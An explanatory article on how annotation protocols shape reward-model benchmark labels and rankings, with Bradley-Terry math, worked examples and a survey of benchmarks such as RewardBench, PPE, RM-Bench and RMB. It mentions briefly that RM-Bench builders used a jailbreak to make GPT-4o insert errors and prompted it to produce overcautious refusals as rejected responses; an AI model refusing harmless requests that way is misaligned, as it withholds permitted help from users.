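# How differences in annotation protocol affect comparisons of reward models

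## Reward models, preference benchmarks and annotation protocols

A reward model gives an AI output a score meant to predict how people would judge it. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for most of what they want from an answer, such as clarity, kindness or caution in the right places. But people can recognise a good answer when they see one, so developers collect human judgments on a sample of answers, train a reward model on those judgments, and use its scores wherever asking a person would be too slow or expensive.

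Developers usually compare reward models on a preference benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with labels marking which response is better. The reward model that most often matches the labels ranks first. The labels come from people, or from AI judges used in their place, and benchmark builders collect them in quite different ways. They may ask doctors or passers-by, for example, and may request an overall preference or separate scores out of five for accuracy and tone.

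### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on records that each contain a prompt, two responses, and which response a human annotator preferred. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) explains that annotators compare responses because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

To turn such comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works equally well for chess players or brands of coffee:

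$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y_1)$ is the reward model's score for the first response. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

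During training, each comparison produces a penalty of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. If the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13; if it scores it two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the average penalty is low. The formula has no term for who made the comparison or what question they were answering, so a doctor's choice and a passer-by's choice enter it in the same form.

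A trained reward model has two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates several answers to one prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm uses the reward model's scores to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring kinds of answer. RLHF is a standard part of alignment training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour toward what people want.

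### How a benchmark compares two reward models

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024) is an early benchmark that uses this measure. Random guessing earns 50%. The margin does not affect the result, so a preferred response that wins by a hundredth of a point counts as much as one that wins by three points.

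This invented example has two reward models, P and Q, and a benchmark of five pairs, each with a response A and a response B.

| Pair | Label | Higher score from P | Higher score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | B |
| 4 | B | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A |

P matches the label on four pairs and Q on three, so P has a pairwise accuracy of 80% and Q has 60%. The two models disagree only on pair 3. Suppose a different group of annotators had labelled that pair B. P's accuracy would fall to 60% and Q's would rise to 80%, putting Q ahead by 20 points. This is a ranking reversal, in which one reward model beats another under one set of labels but loses to it under another. The single changed label moves the gap by 40 points because it makes P wrong and Q right on that pair. In a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, the same change would move the gap by only 0.2 points,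 so a reversal there normally takes many changed labels that mostly favour the same model.

When groups of annotators disagree on a pair such as pair 3, sometimes one group is wrong, but not always. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns against treating preference labels like the answers in a mathematics dataset. The labels are judgments that people make under particular instructions and time pressure. Reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident tone in an answer that is wrong.

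### The parts of an annotation protocol

An annotation protocol is the procedure for producing a label. It covers the question asked, the answer format, who answers, how many annotators answer, and how the dataset's builders combine and filter the answers.

The question annotators are asked matters because "better" is vague. Two studies of medical chatbots asked very different questions, both sensible. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) asked adults in Bangalore which chatbot's advice they would accept. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) asked physicians whether an answer reached the standard of a board-certified doctor replying in writing. Instructions are part of the question too. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject,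 calls them "the spec that actually shapes the labels". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of some 40,000 comparisons, told annotators of computer code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style. It also encouraged web searches and banned the use of language models.

There are three common answer formats. A forced choice makes the annotator pick one response. A graded preference scale also records how strongly the annotator prefers it. Lambert's textbook shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work on Claude, that has no midpoint, so the annotator must favor one response. With separate ratings, the annotator scores each response on its own, for instance from 1 to 5, and the builders derive the preference by comparing the scores. Two responses that both score 4 are tied,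 whereas a forced choice would have produced a winner. Some teams collect more than one kind of answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a workflow in which annotators first score each response on points such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the responses side by side.

That workflow also mixes two ways of handling aspects, the separate qualities that make an answer good. An overall verdict is a single judgment of which response is better, in which the annotator decides how much each aspect matters. An aspect average is a label computed from separate ratings of aspects such as helpfulness and truthfulness, using weights chosen by the builders. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lists five attributes from NVIDIA's earlier data: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If an annotator gives one response 2 for helpfulness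 and 5 for correctness, and the other 5 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, the first response has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.0. But the same annotator might well have picked the second if asked simply which answer is better.

Protocols also differ in their annotator pool, the group from which the builders draw annotators. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. One company supplied the annotators for general, science and code questions, and another supplied those for questions in languages other than English. The first company's annotators tended to make firm judgments, with peaks at "better" in either direction, while the second's labels clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their annotators differently,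 but they also point out that the non-English prompts may have been easier, leaving less to choose between the responses, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

The number of annotators per pair also varies. Draelos and colleagues had one physician per question, while Wang and colleagues required three to five annotators. When only one person judges a pair, the data cannot show whether others would disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotations each, and found that in about 39% of the pairs annotators disagreed about the better response and at least one of them held more than a slight preference. Researchers often summarise such data as a human agreement rate, which is how often two annotators, or an annotator and the final label, choose the same response.

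When several annotators judge the same item, an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or a mean, combines their answers into one label. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) takes the median score of three AI judges. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three doctoral-level annotators discussed their differences until they reached a consensus.

Finally, protocols differ in how they treat ties and disputed items, which is easy to overlook because the finished labels don't record it. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when chatbots should apply a user's stored preferences, keeps only items on which all three annotators agreed. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) keeps a pair only if a human check confirms the preference that automatic scoring produced. Such filters remove noise, but they also remove the questions on which people differ, so a reward model's accuracy on the remaining items is weak evidence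 of how it handles contested cases.

### One medical question under three protocols

An example from Raghunath and colleagues can illustrate Pair 3. Working with two practising physicians, they wrote pairs of chatbot conversations that differ in the treatment at the end. In one pair, a 35-year-old man has a common cold, with a cough, a runny nose, a slight fever and mild muscle aches. Response A follows clinical guidelines and recommends rest, fluids, steam inhalation, and paracetamol if the fever rises. Response B also recommends rest, fluids and steam, but adds five days of antibiotics, which do nothing against a cold but which doctors in India often prescribe for one.

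Under the first protocol, lay adults must choose whose advice they would accept, and the majority choice becomes the label. Raghunath and colleagues put that question to 100 people about three illnesses, and 54% chose the over-treating chatbot for at least two of the three, a majority too small to distinguish from chance. If the cold follows the overall pattern, the label is B. Among participants with no more than a school education, 72% leaned toward the over-treating chatbot, compared with 36% of those with a university degree. A benchmark builder who recruited only graduates would probably have recorded A from the same question. Participants' reasons, such as "We can take rest by ourselves," suggest that many were judging whether the advice amounted to treatment at all.

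Under the second protocol, one physician rates each response separately. Draelos and colleagues had physicians mark each answer as acceptable or problematic and score it from 1 to 5. Their instructions list antibiotics for a viral illness as an example of problematic content. A physician following those instructions would score response B lower, so the label is A.

For the third, suppose three lay annotators use the scale of Wang and colleagues, which runs from −3 (A is much better) to +3 (B is much better) and has no zero. One annotator finds A slightly better and two find B slightly better, so the scores are −1, +1 and +1. A majority vote would choose B. Wang and colleagues instead average the scores and round to the nearest whole number, so the mean of 0.33 becomes 0, a tie. They exclude ties when training reward models, and a benchmark builder who did the same would drop the pair.

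With the other four labels held fixed, P and Q fare as follows.

| Protocol for pair 3 | Label | Accuracy of P | Accuracy of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay adults, forced choice, majority vote | B (antibiotics) | 60% | 80% |
| One physician, separate ratings | A (no antibiotics) | 80% | 60% |
| Three lay adults, graded scale, rounded mean, ties dropped | none | 75% | 75% |

Depending on the annotation protocol, either model can lead or the two can tie. The example is contrived to produce this result. It has five pairs, and annotators disagree on the only pair that separates the models. How often real benchmarks come close to this situation is an empirical question.

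### Comparing whole rankings

Benchmarks usually rank dozens of reward models, so researchers need a number for how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau is a common choice. It looks at every possible pair of models and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of models, $C$ the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ the number in opposite order. The result runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

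Suppose one protocol ranks four reward models P, Q, R, S from best to worst, and another ranks them Q, P, R, S. Of the six pairs of models, five keep their order and one, P and Q, changes it, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the second ranking were S, P, Q, R, three pairs would change and tau would be 0, even though P, Q and R keep their order among themselves. Tau also gives a swap at the bottom the same weight as a swap at the top. A second ranking of P, Q, S, R would also score 0.67, but a developer who wants only the best model would pick P from that ranking and Q from Q, P, R, S. Some researchers prefer Spearman's correlation, which has the same range but is based on how many places each model moves. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses it to compare 20 reward models' benchmark ranks with their ranks in practical use.

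### What is at stake in the choice

A downstream test judges a reward model by the quality of the outputs it selects or of the model trained with it. Developers rely on benchmarks because downstream tests cost much more. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how well their benchmark substitutes for downstream tests. Across 113 reward models, each picking the best of 16 answers, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. When they used 17 reward models for RLHF, the benchmark helped to identify poor ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 led to similar results. Results also dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model in training came from different model families. In the lecture, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and the source of the labels is a further concern.

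When a developer chooses a reward model for alignment training, the labels used in the comparison determine which judgments the winner is good at predicting. A developer who picks Q because lay annotators favoured its scores may train a health chatbot to recommend antibiotics for colds, while one who picks P may get a chatbot whose correct advice many patients ignore. In medicine most developers would prefer the physicians' judgments, but for tone, length or political balance there is often no guideline to decide whose judgments to use. None of this would affect the choice if P beat Q under every reasonable protocol, so the question is when a difference in annotation protocol changes which reward model looks better, rather than only changing some labels.

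Many experiments show that changing the annotation protocol changes the labels, and some show that it changes which text-generating model ranks higher. Neither result establishes that the ranking of reward models would also change. Few experiments test this directly by ranking the same reward models under two protocols on the same items.

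## How published benchmarks obtain their labels

Developers choosing a reward model often look up its accuracy on a few public benchmarks but seldom run an annotation study. Some of the labels in these benchmarks involve no human preference. A label may instead record which of two programs passed its tests, or which of two answers contains a false statement that a researcher told a chatbot to insert.

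### Votes by users of a live platform

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with one part for human preference and one for correctness. The human-preference labels come from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, two randomly selected, anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for an answer or declares a tie. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 strong models appeared about equally often. They then removed duplicates and any conversations that contained personal information or that a moderation tool flagged as potentially harmful. They kept 16,038 of the remaining pairs, with votes from 6,120 people.

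The voters judge answers to their own prompts, so they know what they wanted but may not know which answer is correct. This matters for the 2,564 prompts about mathematics. Each pair also has only one voter, so the labels can't show where people would disagree. Frick and colleagues expect individual quirks to cancel out over thousands of votes, which is reasonable for an average but doesn't make the label on a given pair more reliable. The moderation step also removes many of the dangerous requests on which a developer would most like to test a reward model. Such requests make up much of the safety section of *RewardBench*.

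### Paid annotators and experts

A benchmark builder can hire and screen annotators instead of waiting for votes, as NVIDIA's team did for HelpSteer3-Preference. The main text benchmarks mostly do not use this method. Frick and colleagues ruled out expert annotators to avoid introducing bias, and Malik and colleagues chose tests of correctness for RewardBench 2 because they consider preferences subjective.

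*RewardBench* includes a section of human labels drawn from older preference datasets. This section counts half as much as each of the others in the final score, because the benchmark's builders found the data noisy and the tasks poorly defined. They put the maximum accuracy on some such datasets at 60% to 70%, since annotators disagree with one another. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) relies more on expert judgment. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad built it for reward models that handle images as well as text, and they describe it as expert-annotated. In text benchmarks, experts mostly check labels that a program or a language model has already produced.

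### Correctness checked against a known answer

For the correctness part of PPE, Frick and colleagues used prompts from five existing tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Four language models each answered up to 500 prompts per test, 32 times per prompt. Frick and colleagues marked each response right or wrong with the test's own checking program, which might run code or match the letter of a multiple-choice answer. They dropped prompts that a model nearly always got right or wrong, then paired correct with incorrect responses to the remaining prompts.

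Frick and colleagues use correctness labels as a stand-in for preferences, on the stated assumption that "expert humans would always prefer correct answers over incorrect ones". This is hard to dispute for a sum or a drug dose. It is less secure when the program checks only the final answer, because a model can guess the right option after faulty reasoning. They acknowledge this problem, and it is one reason they dropped prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% of the time.

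Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, defend the same approach, arguing that a response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then appeal to the reader through its style. In their example, a judge comparing answers to a question about the capital of Spain should prefer "Barcelona", which is wrong but attempts the question, to "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't. To build their 350 pairs, they had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style reveals little about which is correct.

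The checking programs had marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting, so Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini grade the responses and dropped those on which the two grades differed. They avoided crowdworkers because, they argue, people short of time may judge hard questions by picking whichever answer sounds more plausible or is longer.

Sometimes the labelling process also produces the reference answer. The mathematics prompts in RewardBench 2 came from real users and had no answer key. Malik and colleagues had several models answer each prompt five times, took the most common answer as correct, used another model to grade the responses against it, and verified every item by hand.

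For prompts with a precise constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", a short program checks which of four responses complies. No program can determine whether a poor response that obeys the constraint is better than a good one that breaks it. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by taking all four responses to a prompt from the same model, so that their general quality is roughly equal. An annotator asked for an overall verdict on less closely matched responses would have to weigh compliance against quality.

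### Pairs with a fault built in

Benchmark builders can also fix the label in advance by making one response worse. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer a factual question, then used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) to make it produce a version with a factual error. Human annotators checked that the good answer was correct and that the bad one contained an error. Liu and colleagues dropped the prompt if either check failed, which removed about two-thirds of the 519 candidates.

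In an example from Liu and colleagues, one response correctly explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a second is identical except that it wrongly says "entanglement" instead. A reward model scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one. To test for such errors systematically, Liu and colleagues produced each response in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The correct response is labelled as better in all nine, because the label depends only on content.

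In safety items, whether a refusal is the preferred or the rejected response depends on the prompt. Refusals are the rejected responses to questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Liu and colleagues generated these refusals by instructing GPT-4o to be overcautious. For dangerous requests, the refusal is preferred, and the rejected response comes from a model without safeguards.

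*RewardBench* has many pairs of this general kind, though the rejected response is often worse because of its source. In one group of 100 chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred response and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote every rejected one. The builders then read the pairs and removed those where the preferred response was wrong. In the mathematics section, people wrote the preferred solutions and a language model wrote the faulty ones, so some of a reward model's accuracy there might come from telling human writing from model writing.

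For 495 items in RewardBench 2, a language model slightly rewrites the user's question, and the benchmark labels answers to the rewritten question as rejected. For example, when a user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected responses discuss its environmental effects or the shift in public opinion afterwards. Malik and colleagues checked that this method worked but did not check each item.

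Frick and colleagues object that deliberately planted errors may differ from the ones models make unprompted. Malik and colleagues found some evidence for this when they built versions of their factuality items with natural errors only, planted errors only, and a mixture. Reward models were least accurate on the natural-only version. High accuracy on planted errors may therefore overstate how well a reward model will do in training, where the errors are natural.

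### Scores from a language model, checked by people

The cheapest way to label thousands of open-ended answers is to have a language model score them. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this for about 3,200 prompts from real users. For each prompt, GPT-4 first listed five key features of a good response, then scored each response on a five-point scale by how well it matched them. *RMB* then paired responses with different scores, leaving out pairs that differed by 2.5 points or more as too easy, which produced over 18,000 pairs.

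To check GPT-4's labels, Zhou and colleagues drew 200 pairs at random from RMB and from RewardBench, and asked three annotators to compare the responses, with no ties allowed. On the RMB pairs, the annotators agreed with GPT-4's label 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. For RewardBench, the figures were 74.8% and 89.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the high harmlessness figure to RewardBench's starker choice between a refusal and a harmful answer, whereas RMB also compares two harmless responses.

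Human annotators disagree with RMB's labels on about one helpfulness pair in four. The human check measures this disagreement but does not reduce it. A reward model that predicted those annotators perfectly would therefore score only about 75% on RMB, while one that copied GPT-4's scoring would score 100%.

*RewardBench* also contains labels from GPT-4 ratings. Its builders read every one of these pairs and discarded about 10% of the responses. In the hardest group, where GPT-4 had rated one response 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6, the two differed mostly in style, such as length. The builders kept GPT-4's preference as long as there was some reason for it.

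#### Two benchmarks from autumn 2026

*DeepResearch RewardBench*, from November 2026, covers research reports that AI systems write after searching the web. For some tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro rates the reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following. For others, o3-mini marks which points from an expert-written rubric each report covers. The builders turned the scores into 331 ranked pairs, triplets and quadruplets, keeping only groups of reports with similar lengths. Three doctoral-level annotators then ranked each group. Their agreement was 63% at first and about 85% after discussion, and the builders discarded the groups still in dispute.

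The annotators worked from the same rubrics as the AI scorers, so their check is good evidence that the scorers applied the rubrics sensibly but weaker evidence that a reader would prefer the winning report. One task asked whether small language models improve more through reinforcement learning or through distillation, which means learning from a larger model's outputs. The preferred report earned 10 of 18 rubric points and the rejected one 6, largely because the rubric gave most weight to explaining why distillation works better. The rejected report had 32 distinct references, some of them recent, while the preferred one referred repeatedly to a single older model and a blog. All three AI judges in the builders' error analysis chose the rejected report. The builders count this as an error by the judges, and attribute nearly two-thirds of the errors they analysed by hand to judges using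 criteria outside the rubric. But the judges never saw the rubric, and a reader who cared about sources might well have agreed with them.

There is also a worry about circularity. If AI models produced the labels, then other AI models may score well on the benchmark because they judge in similar ways, whether or not they judge well. The builders offer several replies:

- Neither Gemini-2.5-Pro nor o3-mini is among the 19 models they tested. GPT-4.1 is, but it helped only with early scoring of some items.
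- People verified all the labels.
- Sequence classifiers, reward models that output a score without writing out a judgment, share no architecture or training data with the scorers, yet their relative rankings are consistent across the parts of the benchmark.

These replies don't address models closely related to the scorers. Gemini-2.5-Flash, from the same family as Gemini-2.5-Pro, has the highest overall score. Kimi-K2-Instruct comes fourth, and the related model K2-Thinking supplied second scores that the builders used to filter the o3-mini items. Two Qwen models rank second and third with no related model among the scorers, so being related to a scorer can't fully explain the high rankings. The benchmark's main finding is that AI judges that write out their verdicts beat classifiers, and a stable order among the classifiers doesn't show that the labels are fair between the two groups.

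*LegalRewardBench*, from October 2026, relies more on people at the start. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each Chinese legal task, based on a reference answer. Simple rules score a few kinds of task. For example, a predicted prison sentence loses one point out of 100 for each month it is off. Gemini-3.1-Pro scores everything else. Each pair also had to pass a check by one of five master's students in law. In one item about an unpaid fine, the preferred response gives the daily surcharge as 3%, as the rubric requires, while the rejected one gives only "a specified proportion".

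In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, two annotators agreed with each other about 79% of the time, and annotators agreed with the automatic preference about 80% of the time. Agreement between annotators was highest on legal drafting, at 96%, compared with 65% to 76% on the other types of task. The guidelines let annotators read the automatic scorer's reasons only for legal drafting, because the documents were so long. Reading the same reasons could explain the higher agreement, though the sample is small and the drafts may have differed more clearly.

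LegalRewardBench also tests for self-preference. For pairs in which the judge model wrote one of the responses, it compares how often the judge chose its own response with how often the label did. None of the listed models favoured itself more than the labels did. This rules out one kind of bias, but is little evidence of whether the labels favour models that reason like Gemini-3.1-Pro. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top three places, which suggests that any such effect is not large.

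### The protocols side by side

In the table, "not stated" means the builders' main description of the labelling gives no figure, and "no people" means the labels themselves come from programs or AI models.

| Benchmark | Question asked | Answer format | Who or what decides | Annotators per item | Aggregation rule | Ties and disputes | Human agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* (main sections) | Which response is correct, on task or rightly cautious? | One of two | Author model, GPT-4 ratings, known bugs; builders check | Not stated | Not stated | Builders remove faulty pairs | Not stated by its builders; 74.8% and 89.1% in the RMB check |
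| RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues | Which response is accurate, compliant or on topic? | One of four; several right answers in one domain | AI graders, programs, design; builders check most domains | Not stated | Two AI graders must agree (factuality); majority of model answers (mathematics) | Drop factuality items on which graders differ; omit contested safety topics | Not stated |
| PPE human preference, Frick and colleagues | Which response do you prefer? | Vote, ties allowed | Chatbot Arena users | 1 | None | Accuracy ignores ties | Not stated |
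| PPE correctness, Frick and colleagues | Does the response pass the test? | Right or wrong | Checking programs | No people | None | Drop prompts with nearly all right or all wrong | Not applicable |
| RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues | Which response is correct, or rightly answers or refuses? | One of two, in nine style pairings | Design and checking programs; annotators verify | Not stated | Not stated | Drop chat prompts that fail the check | Not stated |
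| JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues | Which response is correct? | One of two | Answer keys and tests; GPT-4o-mini | No people | Both graders must agree | Drop responses on which graders differ | Not applicable |
| RMB, Zhou and colleagues | Which response better meets five key features? | Five-point scores, turned into pairs and lists | GPT-4 | No people; 3 in the 200-pair check | None for the labels | Equal scores form no pair; no ties in the check | 75.4% and 78.0%, people with GPT-4 |
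| *DeepResearch RewardBench* | Which report scores higher on the criteria? | Scores, turned into rankings of two to four | Gemini-2.5-Pro or o3-mini; doctoral-level annotators check | 3 | Discussion until consensus | Drop items without consensus | 63%, then about 85% after discussion |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Which response better meets the rubric? | Scores from 0 to 100, turned into pairs | Gemini-3.1-Pro or rules; law students check | 1 | Student and automatic preference must match | Drop mismatches | 79.2% between people; 79.9% with automatic labels |

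The last column has the most gaps, and its figures measure different things. RMB's 75.4% is the agreement between people and GPT-4 on a random sample, while DeepResearch RewardBench's 85% is the agreement among annotators after discussion. The second figure would be higher even if the two benchmarks' labels were equally good.

### What accuracy measures on each benchmark

Malik and colleagues divide benchmarks into those that test correctness and those that test agreement with people or an AI judge, and put RMB and the human-preference part of PPE in the second group. Benchmarks in both groups usually report accuracy. An accuracy of 70% on JudgeBench would mean that a reward model usually identifies the correct answer to a hard question. On RMB, it would mean that the model often ranks responses in the same order as GPT-4, and on the human-preference part of PPE, that it often agrees with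 a single visitor's preference.

The longer, wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat shows how the labels can conflict. A Chatbot Arena visitor who knows no physics might reasonably vote for it over the short, correct one because it looks more thorough. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher would then match the visitor's label but not RM-Bench's. Neither label is a clerical error, since the visitor recorded which answer they liked and Liu and colleagues recorded which answer they had put a mistake in.

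Chance accuracy also varies. It is 50% when there are two responses and 25% on most of RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. A score of 60% is therefore 10 points above chance with two responses and 35 points above chance with four. Four-way items are also harder to pass. A reward model that wins 90% of its individual comparisons would beat all three wrong responses only about 73% of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

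RMB's overall score averages accuracy on pairs with accuracy on longer lists. On a list, the reward model must score the preferred response above at least two others, so random guessing succeeds at most a third of the time. In DeepResearch RewardBench, random guessing puts four reports in exactly the right order one time in 24.

One domain of RewardBench 2 covers ties, using questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model earns credit there for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the right answers' scores closer to each other than to the wrong answers' scores. Ordinary pair labels can't test whether a model scores equally good answers similarly. When AI judges rate responses in the other domains, Malik and colleagues give partial credit if the correct response ties for the top rating.

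Tan and colleagues are stricter with AI judges, showing them each pair twice with the order swapped and counting a judge as wrong if it contradicts itself or declares a tie both times. A judge that picks at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picks the first response would score zero. A reward model that scores each response separately gives the same verdict in either order, so random scores would earn it 50% on the same 350 pairs, twice what the random judge would get.

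## When a change of labels can change a ranking

Any difference in accuracy between two reward models comes from the pairs on which they choose different responses, called the disputed pairs. On every other pair, both models match the label or both miss it, so the label does not affect the gap between them. In the five-pair example, the only disputed pair for P and Q was the one about antibiotics, so its label determined the ranking.

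Whether a new annotation protocol changes the ranking depends less on how many labels it changes than on which labels it changes and which model those changes favour. The new protocol may add random errors spread evenly over the benchmark, or errors that cluster on one kind of pair, such as pairs in which the worse answer is longer. Or its labels may be accurate answers to a different question.

### Random errors

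Suppose annotators get each label wrong with probability $e$, regardless of the pair and of what the models choose. A reward model with true accuracy $a$ then matches the label in two ways. Either the model and the label are both right, which has probability $a(1-e)$, or both are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)e$. With only two responses to choose from, two wrong choices always coincide. Adding the two gives the accuracy that the benchmark records:

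$$a_{\text{obs}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

With $e = 0.2$, a true accuracy of 80% becomes 68%, and 75% becomes 65%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3 because the formula multiplies every gap by $1 - 2e$, here 0.6. If fewer than half the labels are wrong, that factor is positive and the better model keeps the higher expected score. Nikolaou (2026) draws a similar distinction in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, with a rule for choosing between trained models that switches to noise-corrected scores only when the label errors are asymmetric.

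Random errors also impose a ceiling on accuracy. With $e = 0.2$, a perfect reward model scores 80%. The human agreement rate can be used to estimate this ceiling. Two annotators with independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. For $e = 0.2$ that is only 68%, but if the errors are random, the expected ranking is still intact. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a comparison of automatic scorers on political science data, reports both quantities for human choices between statements. Two judgments of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time, and no scorer could have agreed with more than 87.1% of the judgments. For that agreement rate, the formula predicts a similar ceiling of 85.5%.

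Random label errors increase the number of pairs a benchmark needs to rank two models reliably. Suppose P has a true accuracy of 80% and Q of 75%, and they disagree on 15% of pairs, with P right on 10% and Q right on 5%. On a benchmark of $n$ pairs, the measured gap has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.15/n}$. Wrong labels shrink the gap but hardly change its standard error, which depends mostly on how often the models disagree. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the benchmark needs about 240 pairs if the labels are perfect and about 670 if 20% of them are wrong ($e = 0.2$). In general, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 2.8 here and 4 if a quarter of the labels are wrong. With only 240 pairs, a 20% error rate raises the chance of Q finishing ahead from about 2% to about 11%, and adding pairs lowers that chance.

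Real annotation errors are seldom this even. In the usual terms, set out in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), noise is symmetric if every label has the same chance of being wrong, class-conditional if the chance depends only on the true label, and instance-dependent if it varies with the item. In a preference benchmark the true label is "first response" or "second response", so annotators who favour whichever response comes first produce class-conditional noise. This does not change the expected ranking if the benchmark's builder randomises the order and the reward models score each response separately, because each model's accuracy is then the same whether the better response comes first or second.

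Even the Bradley–Terry model implies noise that varies between pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumption behind this. Each annotator misjudges both responses somewhat, and the difference between the two misjudgments follows the same distribution for every pair. Annotators therefore make more errors on close pairs than on clear ones, but length, topic and tone have no separate effect on the error rate. Annotators who overrate long answers violate this assumption.

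### Errors that cluster

Suppose that in 80% of a benchmark's pairs nothing misleads the annotator, and in the other 20% the longer answer is worse but its length may mislead the annotator into preferring it. Reward model Q is slightly more accurate than reward model P on the first group, but Q favors longer answers and P does not.

| | Plain pairs (80%) | Longer answer is worse (20%) | Whole benchmark, correct labels | Whole benchmark, coin-flip labels on the 20% |
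|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 78% | 80% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Q | 82% | 40% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

With correct labels, P leads by 4.8 points. If hurried annotators label the misleading pairs at random, both models score 50% on those pairs. P loses its advantage there, and Q leads by 3.2 points overall because it does better on the plain pairs. Random labels are right half the time, so only 10% of the benchmark's labels have changed. If the same number of errors were spread evenly across the whole benchmark, P would still lead by 3.8 points.

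The general rule is a weighted sum over kinds of pair:

$$\text{observed gap} = \sum_k w_k\,(1 - 2e_k)\,g_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of pairs of kind $k$, $e_k$ is the error rate on them, and $g_k$ is P's true lead on them. Label errors have the same effect as reducing the weight of the pairs they affect. Error rates below 50% can't put P behind if it leads on every kind of pair, but they can if it leads on some kinds and trails on others. In the example, the models tie when 30% of the labels on misleading pairs are wrong, which is 6% of all labels. If errors reverse the order, a benchmark ten times the size with the same error rates would give the same wrong order with greater statistical confidence.

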